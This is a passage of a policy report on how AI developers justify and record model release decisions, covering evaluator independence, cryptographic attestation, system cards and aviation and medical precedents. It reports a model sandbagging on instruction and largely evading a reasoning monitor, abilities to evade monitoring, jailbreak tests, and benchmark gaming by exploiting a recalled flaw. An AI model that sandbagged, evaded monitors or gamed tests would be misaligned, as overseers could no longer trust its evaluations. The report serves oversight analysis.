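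METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk was very low but judged the evidence in the report inadequate to establish it. On that evidence alone, METR would probably have disagreed. It was persuaded partly by its own tests and partly by months of public use of Opus 4.6 without credible reports that the model was automating any dangerous field of research. That record of public use didn't exist when Anthropic released the model in February, so METR's agreement in May is much better support for the conclusion that the risk was very low than for Anthropic's decision to release the model.

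The review also had limits. METR saw only summaries of the follow-up conversations and did not assess the sections on chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic could have vetoed publication. It did not, and it removed nothing from the text, but a reader cannot tell how many reviews a company has suppressed.

### When the evidence is redacted

Outside reviewers can also check what a company leaves out of a public report. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic let METR read five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version. METR thought that publishing them would have some downside for Anthropic without telling the public much more about the risk, although the company could have released part of one. METR also said the passages had not greatly influenced its conclusions. A reader who trusts METR can therefore give the omissions little weight.

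That was not possible in November. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had on 15 July were low, but said those models had plausibly crossed the company's early warning threshold. According to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by the commentator thezvi, a companion study put the recent pace of progress at about twice that of March 2024 to October 2025, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. Anthropic's threshold is a doubling of the earlier pace, so this estimate bears on it more directly than UNN's account suggested, but the range is too wide to show whether the threshold was crossed.

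An outsider cannot settle the matter because Anthropic redacted some of the findings that most informed METR's conclusions about risk, as METR disclosed. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish conceded that the company had "redacted a lot" and that this makes METR's work harder to check. He argued that details of what is speeding up the research would help competitors go faster too, increasing the danger that worries METR. The argument is plausible, but without those details the public has to rely on METR's judgment of the most important evidence.

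### Evaluators inside the company

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei pledged to bring outside evaluators into Anthropic with access comparable to an employee's, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. An evaluator who works inside a company can follow a model through training and ask about decisions as staff make them, instead of receiving a nearly finished model shortly before launch.

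Anthropic's first choice was Faculty, an AI business owned by the consultancy Accenture. Anthropic pays for the work. *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, in Tom's Guide, reports that the two companies have run a joint business group since December 2025. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess.

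The arrangement with METR, announced on 15 October, looks more independent. Six METR employees have desks at Anthropic, company laptops and roughly the same internal tools as the company's own risk assessors. They cannot see customer data, privileged legal advice or, in most cases, the design of the models, since METR also works with competitors. Anthropic has no veto and may demand redactions only in narrow categories fixed in advance, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*. METR can say publicly if it thinks a redaction is excessive. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* describes METR as the only evaluator so far in the highest of three tiers. Evaluators in the lowest tier, such as the biosafety group SecureBio, do narrow reviews and need Anthropic's permission to publish.

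The right to publish was new. In June, METR (2026) noted that OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was published five days after METR's new terms, but the work was done under an older agreement that included a veto. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* cites two people who said that Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict editorial control over embedded evaluators on 5 October. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all its discussions, and OpenAI said it wanted only to redact confidential information.

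OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. Apollo will have six people inside OpenAI for four months and will publish two reports. It may not publish information from conversations with employees unless it can establish that information independently or OpenAI formally attests to it. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can tell readers. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi welcomes the choice of partners but argues that the agreements fall short of the employee-level access Altman had promised.

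The rule on conversations protects OpenAI from having a careless remark reported as fact. But an evaluator who hears about a problem from a worried engineer may have to ask the company to confirm it, and engineers may be reluctant to speak at all. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that OpenAI dismissed three employees in October, saying they had broken its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believe the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators, but OpenAI disputes this.

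Companies do have reason to worry about leaks. In August, METR reported in its *Updates* that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models and later probed its systems, though METR believes they reached nothing sensitive. Having evaluators work on secure premises and company laptops removes much of that risk without giving the company any say over their conclusions.

It is harder to make evaluators financially independent of developers. An evaluator that depends on a developer's fees has a reason to please the developer, and under both the Illinois audits and the White House Accord, each company hires its own auditor. METR avoids this problem by relying on donors, who committed about $71 million in the six months to August. But donations may not be enough to fund evaluations of every developer, and even an independently funded evaluator needs the company to grant it access.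 From AAL-3 upwards, Brundage and colleagues would require someone other than the audited company to pay. Developers could, for example, pay a levy into a common fund whose managers choose the auditors.

### Binding a test report to a file

A report is useless if it describes a different model from the one on sale, and cryptography can prevent that mismatch. Suppose the invented developer from the first section has a model with 200 billion parameters, stored at two bytes each in a 400-gigabyte file. Its specialists sent the model 200 dangerous requests and received usable help with two. They can attach that result to the file in four steps.

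1. They run the file through a hash function such as SHA-256, which turns data of any length into a fingerprint of 256 bits, usually written as 64 characters. The chance that a randomly altered file has the same fingerprint is about 1 in 10^77.
2. They calculate a second fingerprint for the test report.
3. They write a short statement that contains both fingerprints, the score, the date and the name of the test, and they sign it with a secret key.
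4. They enter the signed statement in a public log that nobody can quietly edit.

A customer who has downloaded the weights can then check the signature and compare the fingerprints. If the signature is valid and the fingerprints match, the specialists have vouched for that score on that exact file. They cannot later substitute a more favorable report, because its fingerprint would not match.

Software engineers have standard tools for this. In-toto is a format for signed statements about how someone made or checked a file. Sigstore ties signatures to an identity, such as an email account, and keeps the public log. SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) grades how well a supplier protects a program's provenance, the record of its origin. Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos (2026) observe in *Attesting LLM Pipelines* that SLSA and Sigstore largely do not cover matters specific to AI,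 such as which data went into a model.

Tan and colleagues propose a "promotion gate" that automatically checks signed claims about a model before an organisation lets it into a trusted environment. The claims cover how the developer trained the model (data, code, settings) and how others can safely use it (file format, embedded code, scan results, a summary of tests). The gate verifies the signatures, scans the files for malicious code, then allows, quarantines or blocks the model and records the decision. If a team downloads an unsigned model in a format that can run hidden code when opened, the gate quarantines it and lists what is missing.

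This release gate is unusually complete in that it has a default for missing evidence. But its purpose is narrower than a safety framework's, since it mainly protects organisations from tampered files. An acknowledged limitation is that scanning cannot reliably reveal a backdoor in a model's behaviour. The design and a plan for testing it have been published, but no results yet.

A signature also doesn't expire by itself, and two other proposals try to fix that. *SAGE* (Eslamimehr, 2026) would include the thresholds, the approval and an expiry date in the signed statement along with the tests. *AI Deployment Authorisation* (Saparning, 2026) describes a certificate that the issuer can revoke after a serious incident, with the revocation published where insurers and regulators can see it.

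### What breaks the link

The invented developer now makes three ordinary changes to its product.

| Change | Does the fingerprint of the weights still match? | What happens to the test result |
|---|---|---|
| It compresses the weights from 16 bits to 4 bits per parameter, which shrinks the file to 100 gigabytes | No | The check fails, although the model may behave almost as before |
| It writes a new system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before each conversation | Yes | The check passes, although the model may now answer requests that it used to refuse |
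| It replaces the classifier that blocks dangerous answers | Yes | The check passes, although the protection may be weaker |

Changes that leave the fingerprint intact are more dangerous because they give false assurance. Suppose that, without a classifier, the model would give usable help with 40 of the 200 requests. A classifier that stops 95 per cent of those answers lets 2 through, which meets the developer's criterion. If the developer then switches to a cheaper classifier that stops only 80 per cent, 8 get through. The product now fails the criterion by a wide margin, but the signature on the weights is still valid.

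The developer can reduce the problem by signing a list of fingerprints for the system prompt, the classifier and its settings, and the tools the model can use, so that a change to any of them would show up. Brundage and colleagues call such changes "configuration drift" and mention others that are harder to list, such as rules that send some users' questions to a different model at certain times of day. They conclude that auditors need to monitor a live service continuously.

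Customers with hosted access never receive the weights, so they have no file to check. They can verify that the specialists tested a file with a certain fingerprint, but they have only the developer's word that its servers are running that file.

### Proving that a test ran on a hidden model

Publishing the weights would remove this difficulty, but it could not be undone. Two techniques are meant to give similar assurance while keeping the weights secret.

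One method uses secure hardware. Some processors can run a program in a sealed area of memory, called an enclave, that even the machine's owner is not supposed to be able to read. The processor takes a fingerprint of the program and signs it with a key that the manufacturer built in. The developer and the evaluator first inspect the testing program and use the signed fingerprint to confirm that the enclave is running it. The developer then sends in the encrypted weights, and the evaluator sends in the encrypted questions. The enclave runs the test and issues a signed record of the score, with fingerprints of the weights, the questions and the program. This keeps the model hidden from the evaluator and the questions hidden from the developer, which therefore cannot train its next model to pass them.

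*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) describes a prototype that ran standard tests on Llama 3.1, an open model from Meta. Customers could use the same method to confirm that they are talking to the model that passed. Zhu and colleagues (2024) measured a slowdown of less than 10 per cent for typical language-model queries on Nvidia's H100 chips in secure mode, so speed need not be a serious obstacle. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried software for evaluations that protect both parties on such chips, but Brundage and colleagues report that the trials involved only small systems that were not in commercial use.

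With secure hardware, an outsider trusts the chipmaker instead of the developer, but the developer usually has the machine in its own building. In October 2025, academic researchers published TEE.fail, an attack that extracted secret keys from these processors using equipment that cost less than $1,000 and attached to a server's memory. Someone with such a key could forge the signed record, so an evaluator would want the test to run on a machine that neither side controls alone.

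The other technique, the zero-knowledge proof, relies on mathematics instead of a chip. The developer publishes a value that commits it to one set of weights without revealing them. After running the model, the developer produces a proof that those weights give a particular answer to a particular question. Anyone can check the proof without learning the weights.

Producing these proofs takes much more computing time. Sun, Li and Zhang (2024) reported in *zkLLM* that a proof for a model with 13 billion parameters took just under 15 minutes to produce and was under 200 kilobytes. If the time grows in proportion to model size, each proof for the invented developer's 200-billion-parameter model would take nearly 4 hours, and 200 proofs would take about a month on the same equipment. More machines would shorten that time, but an agent that takes hundreds of steps in a single task would make it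 far longer. These proofs also generally require converting the model's arithmetic to whole numbers, so the version they cover may differ slightly from the one customers use, as a compressed version does.

With these signed files and proofs, an outsider could establish which model someone tested, with which questions, and what score it got. Experts would still have to judge whether the questions were any good. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies loss of control over AI, says in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is very hard to make sure results reveal much beyond the specific settings of a test. METR read the questions in Anthropic's staff survey and found that the survey could not distinguish a 1 per cent chance from a 49 per cent chance. That flaw would have remained even if Anthropic had signed the survey, entered it in a public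 log and proved mathematically that it had added up all 16 answers correctly.

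## What public record do release decisions leave, and how complete is it?

METR found the flaw in Anthropic's staff survey because it could read the questions. Most outsiders can read only what a developer publishes, and the system card is usually the most complete document. The card for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is a good test of how much outsiders can learn from a system card, because it is long and covers the company's first model at the Critical cyber level.

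### What OpenAI published about Astra

OpenAI published the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) on 3 September, the day it began rolling out the model. The table lists the steps of the release decision in order.

| Step | What OpenAI published | What an outsider still lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | The definition of Critical cyber capability | How many hardened systems a model must defeat to reach it |
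| Test results | Scores from internal and outside tests, and accounts of attacks on a browser and an operating system | Pass marks for the cyber tests |
| Safeguards | Refusals, classifiers, live monitoring, account bans and vetted access, with many test results | The internal Safeguards Report |
| Residual risk | Several specific weaknesses | An overall estimate and a limit to compare it with |
| Decider | The Safety Advisory Group, which made a recommendation, and "OpenAI leadership" | Who in the leadership decided, when, and whether anyone disagreed |
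| Reasons | A statement that the safeguards are sufficient | The argument that connects the results to that statement |

The biology tests are the easiest to follow because OpenAI gives a threshold for each. One has 60 questions on practical laboratory knowledge and a threshold of 80 per cent. Astra scored 63.33 per cent, or 38 correct answers. OpenAI then counted refusals as correct, since a model that refuses may still know the answer, and this raised the score to 90 per cent, or 54 answers, which is over the threshold. Readers who disagree with the adjustment can compare the original score with the threshold instead.

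OpenAI gives no such thresholds for the cyber tests. Astra scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can exploit known software flaws, but OpenAI suspected that it had memorised some of them during training. It succeeded 31.5 per cent of the time on a newer set of flaws. In another test, Astra spent 29 hours breaking into a version of a browser that turned out to lack some protections, and then 12 more adapting the attack to the official release. In tests by the security company Irregular, Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34, but Irregular observed no successful attack on a fully hardened target.

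This leaves room to argue that Astra falls short of Critical, but OpenAI chose that stricter label, so the doubt does not make the release look more dangerous.

By contrast, OpenAI concluded that Astra is below the High threshold for AI research. Astra solved 32 of 41 real bugs from OpenAI's experiments, or 78.05 per cent. OpenAI writes that this score is below its threshold for High but does not give the threshold in the text. If the threshold were 80 per cent, one more solved bug would have put Astra over it.

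### Where the chain breaks

An outsider can follow OpenAI's reasoning about its capability findings fairly well, but its conclusion that the safeguards are good enough is harder to follow. OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5 per cent of a set of cyber jailbreak attempts, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Four private red-teaming organisations found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's severity criteria. OpenAI's own searches did find new jailbreaks, which it then took steps to block.

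These results are encouraging, but OpenAI does not say how much worse they would have had to be for it to hold the model back. OpenAI had already said in *Path to Astra* (2026), published two days before the card, that it believed the safeguards were sufficient for release. It was still running a new round of red-teaming at the time.

OpenAI also concludes that it would probably be unable to reliably catch covert sandbagging, which is deliberate underperformance in a test. This weakness affects the capability findings too. When OpenAI told Astra to sandbag on questions about dangerous knowledge and to hide it, a monitor that read the model's written reasoning caught fewer than 11 per cent of the deliberate errors, compared with nearly 100 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol.

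A low score is weaker evidence of safety if the model could have faked it. OpenAI responds that Astra did this only when instructed to, and that in other tests it was more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to respect restrictions. The company also promises not to accept further loss of monitoring "beyond a limit" unless it finds new ways to show that models are aligned. It does not state the limit, so outsiders cannot tell how close Astra came to it.

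### Cards that change after release

OpenAI has edited the Astra card several times. On 9 September it rewrote parts of the alignment section and removed a chart that it considered confusing. On 22 September it corrected health scores that a misconfigured test had distorted. The change log describes these edits, but a reader of the current card cannot see the removed chart.

Anthropic made a more important change to its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. It released the models on 9 June, then replaced a Fable safeguard that limits help with developing advanced AI models. By 11 June it had rewritten the card to match. It also deleted a footnote about how models behaved with the earlier safeguard. The current card therefore no longer describes the product as it was when Anthropic decided to release it.

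Readers may need corrections to judge a test result. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5 first reported that the company had trained the model only on the public training questions of ARC-AGI-1, a puzzle benchmark. The company later corrected this to say that it had also trained on the public test questions. The correction did not invalidate the reported scores, which came from a separate set of questions that the company had not used in training.

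The log in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 records changes as small as a score falling from 70.7 to 70.6 per cent. It also records a change to Anthropic's promise to produce sabotage risk reports for "all future models" more capable than Opus 4.5. Anthropic changed the quoted words to "all future frontier models" and explains that this matches the original commitment in the Opus 4.5 card. Readers can check that explanation only if the older card is still available.

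Old versions matter even more when a release decision relies on an earlier one. In Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, part of the safety case is that the model is no more capable overall than Fable 5, which Anthropic had already judged to pose very low alignment risk. Checking that argument requires the Fable 5 card too.

Outsiders have begun to keep their own archives. ConductAtlas (2026) stores dated versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 card with a fingerprint of each. In September it detected a new version in which only the list of related articles had changed. When a fingerprint changes, readers therefore still have to compare the two versions to see whether the difference matters.

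### Seven kinds of record

System cards are one of several records that a release can leave.

| Record | Who must publish it | When | Does the public keep access to old versions? | Would a refusal or delay appear? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System card | Nobody in general, though a developer can use one to meet SB 53 | Usually on release day | Sometimes; change logs are more common than full archives | Only if the developer mentions it |
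| Periodic risk report | Anthropic, under its own policy | Every three to six months | Each report has a date, but later edits can alter it | Possibly, since reports cover some internal models |
| Framework change log | Large developers in California must publish and justify material changes | Within 30 days of a change | Anthropic's log goes back to its first policy | No, because it covers rules and not individual decisions |
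| SB 53 transparency report | Every frontier developer | Before or at deployment | Not guaranteed; developers keep redacted information privately for five years | No, because only deployment triggers it |
| Summary of an EU Model Report | Code signatories, if necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk | No fixed date | Not guaranteed | Not as a rule |
| Reports by CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute | Nobody | When the institute or developer chooses | Varies | Only by choice |
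| Government registers | China's internet regulator; providers of most high-risk systems in the EU from December 2027 | In batches in China; before sale in the EU | China publishes dated batches; EU entries show whether a system is still on sale | No |

A decision not to release a model triggers none of these duties. When delays become public, it is usually because the company wants to explain them or customers notice. OpenAI disclosed that it had delayed parts of Astra's development and release, and that it restarted a large training run on 28 August. Customers could see the delay to GPT-5.6 because OpenAI first offered only a limited preview. Both models were eventually released, but if a developer quietly abandoned a model after a bad test, the public might never learn that the test had taken place.

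Government testers' findings can also reach the public through the developer. OpenAI's card includes results from the UK AI Security Institute, which found that Astra has abilities that could help it evade monitoring. OpenAI also reports that the institute had limited time, could not complete its tests of Astra as an agent, and made no claim about how well monitoring works overall. Readers still depend on OpenAI's account of the institute's work.

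### What the indices measure

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) scores developers out of 100 on what they disclose about their models. The average was 37 in 2023, 58 in 2024 and 40.69 in 2025. Part of the fall may be due to changes in the index, which added questions in 2025 and included Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI for the first time.

The three companies that scored highest on the index sell mainly to businesses. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI scored in the middle, and the researchers suggest these companies want to avoid a low score but have little reason to aim for a high one. Companies that prepared their own reports and worked more closely with the researchers scored considerably higher, so the index partly measures the effort companies put into taking part. It also covers much more than release decisions, and a company could score well by describing its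 training data without explaining why it released a model.

The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index relies more on judgement. In the July 2026 edition, seven researchers and governance experts graded nine companies in six categories, using public data and information the companies supplied. NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns* reports that Anthropic got the best overall grade, a C+, and that no company got an A in any category. Alibaba, DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI did not answer the institute's survey, so their grades may reflect missing information as well as poor practice. Mistral, which came last, objected that the index does not suit its approach to developing models. The institute listed no newer edition in early December.

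Neither index checks each system card against the developer's promises. The closest equivalents are reviews of single cases, such as the Midas Project's complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex and METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports. These can reveal faults that a general score would miss. But the reviewers chose the cases, and companies chose some of the reviewers, so the reviews cannot show how often developers keep their commitments.

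A longer card makes such a check easier only if the additional pages include the criterion and the reasons. thezvi, in *GPT 5.5*, calls OpenAI's card for that model "stingy" compared with Anthropic's, which are much longer.

### Late and missing documents

In 2025 three prominent releases lacked a card on launch day. Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available on 25 March and published a short model card 22 days later, on 16 April. It said the first version was experimental and that it had planned to publish a card when the model became generally available. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April without a system card, saying the model was not a frontier model. xAI launched Grok 4 on 9 July and published a card 42 days later, on 20 August. An adviser to xAI said at launch that the company had tested for dangerous capabilities, but it had not published the results.

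SB 53 would have weakened Google's explanation. If Gemini 2.5 Pro was above the law's computing threshold, Google would have had to publish the report as soon as outsiders could use the model for ordinary purposes, whatever the company called the release. The same reasoning applies to Grok 4. OpenAI's explanation might still have held, because the law exempts models below the threshold and GPT-4.1 may be one of them. OpenAI has not disclosed how much computing power it used to train the model.

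Since the law took effect in January 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic have published cards for major models, including Astra and Fable 5, on release day. OpenAI also added an appendix to the Astra card on the day it launched two cheaper models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. OpenAI handled those two models better than GPT-4.1, but both companies had usually published cards on time before the law. A better test of the law's effect would compare the number of days between release and publication for every frontier developer before and after January 2026.

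Supporting documents can still be published after a model's release. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 on 5 February and published its sabotage risk report five days later. Customers were therefore using the model before outsiders could examine Anthropic's argument that the risk was "very low but not negligible".

### When secrecy is justified

Developers have good reasons to withhold some details. During testing, Astra found previously unknown flaws in widely used software. OpenAI withheld the product names and methods of attack because some systems might still be unpatched, but it could publish more once the software makers have fixed the flaws. OpenAI also withheld its scenarios for biological attacks from the public, though it showed them to selected outside experts. Those scenarios may remain dangerous for much longer.

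Test questions can also lose their value once they are public. In one ExploitBench task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it was given, recalled a different published flaw and used that instead. It got credit without showing the skill the task was meant to measure. But a developer can keep the questions secret and still publish how many there are, the pass mark and the score, as OpenAI did for its 60-question biology test.

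Trade secrets can justify leaving out how a classifier works or how a company trained its model, but not who made the decision and when. OpenAI also seems to have little reason to keep its limit on lost monitoring secret. An attacker might learn something from a published limit about how often monitors fail, but OpenAI already publishes many of those failure rates.

Redaction works best when the developer marks each cut and gives a reason, and when an independent reviewer reads the full text, as METR did for Anthropic's sabotage report. Confidential filing, as with the EU's Model Reports, benefits the public only if the regulator has enough staff to read the reports and can announce what it finds.

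On release day, developers could publish a cryptographic hash (a digital fingerprint) of the full internal report, which would take little effort and reveal nothing about the report's contents. If a court or regulator later obtained the report, it could use the hash to confirm that nobody had rewritten it after an accident.

### The minimum record

An outsider needs enough information to apply the developer's rule to the evidence and see whether they reach the same decision. The table shows a minimum record for the invented developer from the first section, whose rule allows the model to give usable answers to at most 2 of 200 dangerous requests.

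| What the record must contain | Example |
|---|---|
| The exact product and who will get it | Version 3.1, for paying customers, with fingerprints of the weights, system prompt and classifier |
| The criterion and when the developer set it | At most 2 usable answers in 200, set on 1 February |
| The evidence, who produced it and its limits | 2 in 200 on 3 March; outside specialists had five days and did not test the model with software tools |
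| The safeguards that the result depends on | A classifier; without it, the model gave 40 usable answers |
| The residual risk and the accepted limit | The true failure rate on similar requests could be about 3.6 per cent; the company accepts up to 4 per cent |
| The decider, the date and any dissent | The head of safety, on 5 March; one reviewer wanted a longer test |
| The reasons, and what would reverse the decision | A six-week trial with partners revealed no misuse; the company will withdraw access if a jailbreak works on most requests |
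| What is missing and who has seen it | The 200 requests, which a named outside evaluator has read; a fingerprint of the full report |
| Earlier failures and later changes | Version 3.0 failed on 10 February with 9 usable answers, which delayed the release by a month; every edit has a date and the old text stays online |

Most of these entries would fit on two pages, and none of them would help an attacker much. A model that never reached customers would have no such record, so the developer would also need to publish, perhaps once a year, how many proposed releases it had approved, delayed and refused, with a general reason for each delay or refusal.

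## How is safety-critical software released in aircraft, medical devices and cars?

The US government approves an airliner, including its software, before an airline can carry passengers in it. It also reviews most medical devices of moderate or high risk before sale. But it lets carmakers certify their own cars, and intervenes if a defect appears. All of these arrangements have the seven parts of a release gate, and some have decades of results, though whether any would suit AI models is a separate question.

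### How the danger of a failure sets the evidence

Most makers of airliner software follow DO-178C, a standard that the US aviation body RTCA published in December 2011 with its European counterpart, EUROCAE. In *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017), the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) does not require the standard but accepts it as one way to comply with the safety rules. The FAA says a company that chooses the standard should meet every objective that applies to its software. The EU's aviation agency, EASA, gives nearly the same guidance in *AMC 20-115D Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12 and RTCA DO-178*.

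An objective is a result that the developer must demonstrate, for example that the source code can be traced to written requirements. The number of objectives depends on the worst effect a failure could have on the aircraft, which engineers determine in a separate safety assessment. The table's failure descriptions and totals come from Umer (2025), *A Practical Implementation of Customized Scrum-Based Agile Framework in Aerospace Software Development*, and its figures on independent checking come from *DO-178C Guidance* by Rapita Systems, a testing company.

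| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Objectives | Of these, checked independently | What the tests must exercise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Loss of the aircraft and multiple deaths | 71 | 33 | Every condition, shown to affect its decision on its own |
| B | Serious or fatal injuries to a few people | 69 | 21 | Every outcome of every decision |
| C | Much heavier workload for the crew, or physical distress | 62 | 8 | Every statement in the code |
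| D | Slight loss of capability or comfort | 26 | 5 | Every requirement |
| E | None | 0 | 0 | Nothing |

Published counts differ slightly. *Making the Implicit Explicit*, a NASA paper by Holloway, gives 63 objectives for Level C, and some tables list three fewer independent checks at every level. A check is independent if the person doing it did not produce the work. That person can still work for the same company, so in ISO/IEC's terms the result is a first-party attestation.

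To illustrate the last column, suppose a program deploys a brake if the aircraft is on the ground and the throttle is idle, or if the pilot has pressed an override button. One test could run every statement, and two would cover both outcomes, deploying the brake and leaving it alone. Level A requires at least four, because the tester has to show that changing each of the three conditions alone can change the outcome. A decision with ten conditions requires at least 11 tests, far fewer than the 1,024 possible combinations.

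DO-178C relies on objectives because testing alone cannot show that software meets aviation's limit of one catastrophic failure in a billion flight-hours. Showing this with 95 per cent confidence would take about 340,000 years of failure-free operation.

The standard gives little explanation of why meeting its objectives should make software safe. Holloway tried to reconstruct the argument. In his preliminary sorting of the 71 objectives for Level A, only 21 bear directly on whether the finished software is correct, while 36 give reasons for confidence in that conclusion and 14 provide context. He also found an unstated assumption that correct software is safe, provided that engineers working on the whole aircraft have identified the hazards and given the programmers the right requirements.

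### Four reviews and a certificate

Under the FAA's *Software Approval Guidelines* (2003), officials could review a project at four stages.

| Review | When it took place | What the reviewers wanted to know |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | After the company had finished most of its plans | Would following the plans satisfy the standard? |
| Development | With at least half of the requirements, design and code typically complete | Is the company following its plans? |
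| Verification | With at least half of the testing data typically complete | Are the tests thorough enough? |
| Final | After the final build and all verification | Does the finished software meet every objective? |

Reviewing half-finished work lets the company correct a fault in its methods before repeating it everywhere. The reviewers check samples. They might trace one requirement from the aircraft's design through the code to the test result, and treat a missing link as a sign of wider problems.

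The FAA's *Software Approval Guidelines* (2017) deleted the description of the four reviews to allow more flexibility. The FAA's *Software Approval Guidelines* (2018) makes the number of reviews, "if any", depend on factors such as the software's level, its novelty and the applicant's experience. An experienced company with a familiar product may therefore have little contact with the regulator. If the FAA decides not to take part, the company can treat the objectives for liaising with officials as met once it has produced the required documents.

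At the end, the company submits its certification plan, an index identifying the exact configuration of the software, and a Software Accomplishment Summary, which explains how the finished product complies and lists unresolved problems. The company keeps most of the other evidence and must produce it on request.

Before an official test, an FAA inspector also checks that the software came from the controlled library, that staff loaded it according to approved instructions, and that the version number in the equipment is correct. A signed fingerprint serves the same purpose for a file of model weights.

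The FAA then certifies the design of the whole aircraft, including its software. Without this approval, called a type certificate, the manufacturer cannot deliver the aircraft to airlines for normal service. If the manufacturer later modifies approved software, it has to analyse what the change affects and repeat the relevant verification. If a danger appears in service, the FAA can issue an airworthiness directive, which legally requires operators to fix it or stop flying the affected aircraft.

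The public can read these directives and a data sheet for each type certificate. The Accomplishment Summary, the code and the test results stay with the company and the regulator.

The safety record of aircraft software was excellent until the late 2010s. Holloway, writing about a year after DO-178C appeared, noted that investigators had not attributed any fatal commercial accident to a software error. He added that nobody could be sure the method would keep working without knowing why it had worked.

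Software can change often and still pass a strict gate. Umer compared two projects at one aerospace company and found that the project with short cycles needed 76 per cent less effort per requirement and had less than half the defect density, while still meeting the Level A objectives. With only two projects, the difference could also be due to the teams or the products. The short cycles also meant repeating some verification work.

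### How delegation failed on the 737 MAX

The FAA has never had enough engineers to check every finding itself, so the law lets it delegate the work to qualified people outside the agency, including the manufacturer's own employees. These designees examine evidence and make findings on the FAA's behalf while the manufacturer pays their salaries. When Boeing developed the 737 MAX, about 1,500 Boeing employees worked in the company's delegated organisation, and an FAA office with a few dozen staff oversaw them.

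The Boeing 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted further forward, which changed how it handled in some manoeuvres. Boeing added software called MCAS that could push the nose down without a command from the pilot, based on the reading from a single sensor. False readings set off MCAS repeatedly on a Lion Air flight on 29 October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight on 10 March 2019. Both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people in total.

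MCAS appears to have done what Boeing specified, so better testing of the code against its requirements would probably not have prevented the crashes. The mistake came earlier, when Boeing classified an unintended activation in normal flight as a "major" failure, two steps below catastrophic, because it assumed that pilots would recognise the problem and respond within seconds. The US National Transportation Safety Board found in 2019 that Boeing had not tested how pilots would react to the many alarms that a faulty sensor would also trigger. The software was correct but its requirements were unsafe, which is the weak point in the assumption Holloway had identified.

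The FAA's delegation of certification work to Boeing made the mistake harder to catch. During development, Boeing raised the limit on how far MCAS could move the tail surface in one activation from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees, and some key FAA reviewers did not learn of the change. In October 2019, an international panel of aviation authorities concluded that the FAA had known too little about MCAS to judge independently whether Boeing's certification work was adequate. In 2021, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA group that decided how much training MAX pilots needed.

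Designees were also under pressure from their employer. The House transportation committee reported in 2020 that 39 per cent of the designees who responded to a 2016 internal Boeing survey had perceived potential undue pressure.

Congress responded in December 2020 with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. It made four changes that bear directly on the release decision:

- The FAA must approve individual designees, whom the company previously appointed with less involvement from the regulator.
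- Managers who interfere with a designee's work for the FAA expose the company to civil penalties.
- Manufacturers must disclose safety-critical information, including details of systems that can move the flight controls without a pilot's direct command.
- The FAA may not delegate findings on critical design features until it has checked the underlying assumptions about how people will behave.

The last change addresses the error behind MCAS most directly, because it makes the regulator examine the assumption that the rest of the evidence depends on. Congress kept delegation. In February 2024, an expert panel created by the act reported that Boeing's reorganisation of its delegated unit had reduced opportunities for retaliation, but that managers could still affect a designee's pay and furlough ranking.

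### Medical devices go through two gates

Makers of medical software first have to satisfy themselves that the product is ready. Many follow IEC 62304, an international standard published in 2006 and amended in 2015, which the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) recognises. The standard sorts software into Class A, which cannot cause injury, Class B, which could cause a minor injury, and Class C, which could cause a serious injury or death.

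Its release clause requires the manufacturer to finish verification, list the known faults that remain, record which version it is releasing, archive that version, and make sure customers receive an uncorrupted copy. For Classes B and C, the manufacturer must also document how it built the software and show that no remaining fault creates an unacceptable risk.

The standard therefore allows a manufacturer to sell software with known faults if it gives its reasons. But the manufacturer also decides which risks are acceptable, under a companion standard on risk management. For example, a company might reasonably release an infusion pump whose screen sometimes shows the wrong time zone, but it should not release the pump if that fault could shift the time of a dose.

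The FDA operates the second gate. It exempts many simple products, and most others take one of three routes.

| Route | Usual product | What the FDA decides | What the public can read |
|---|---|---|---|
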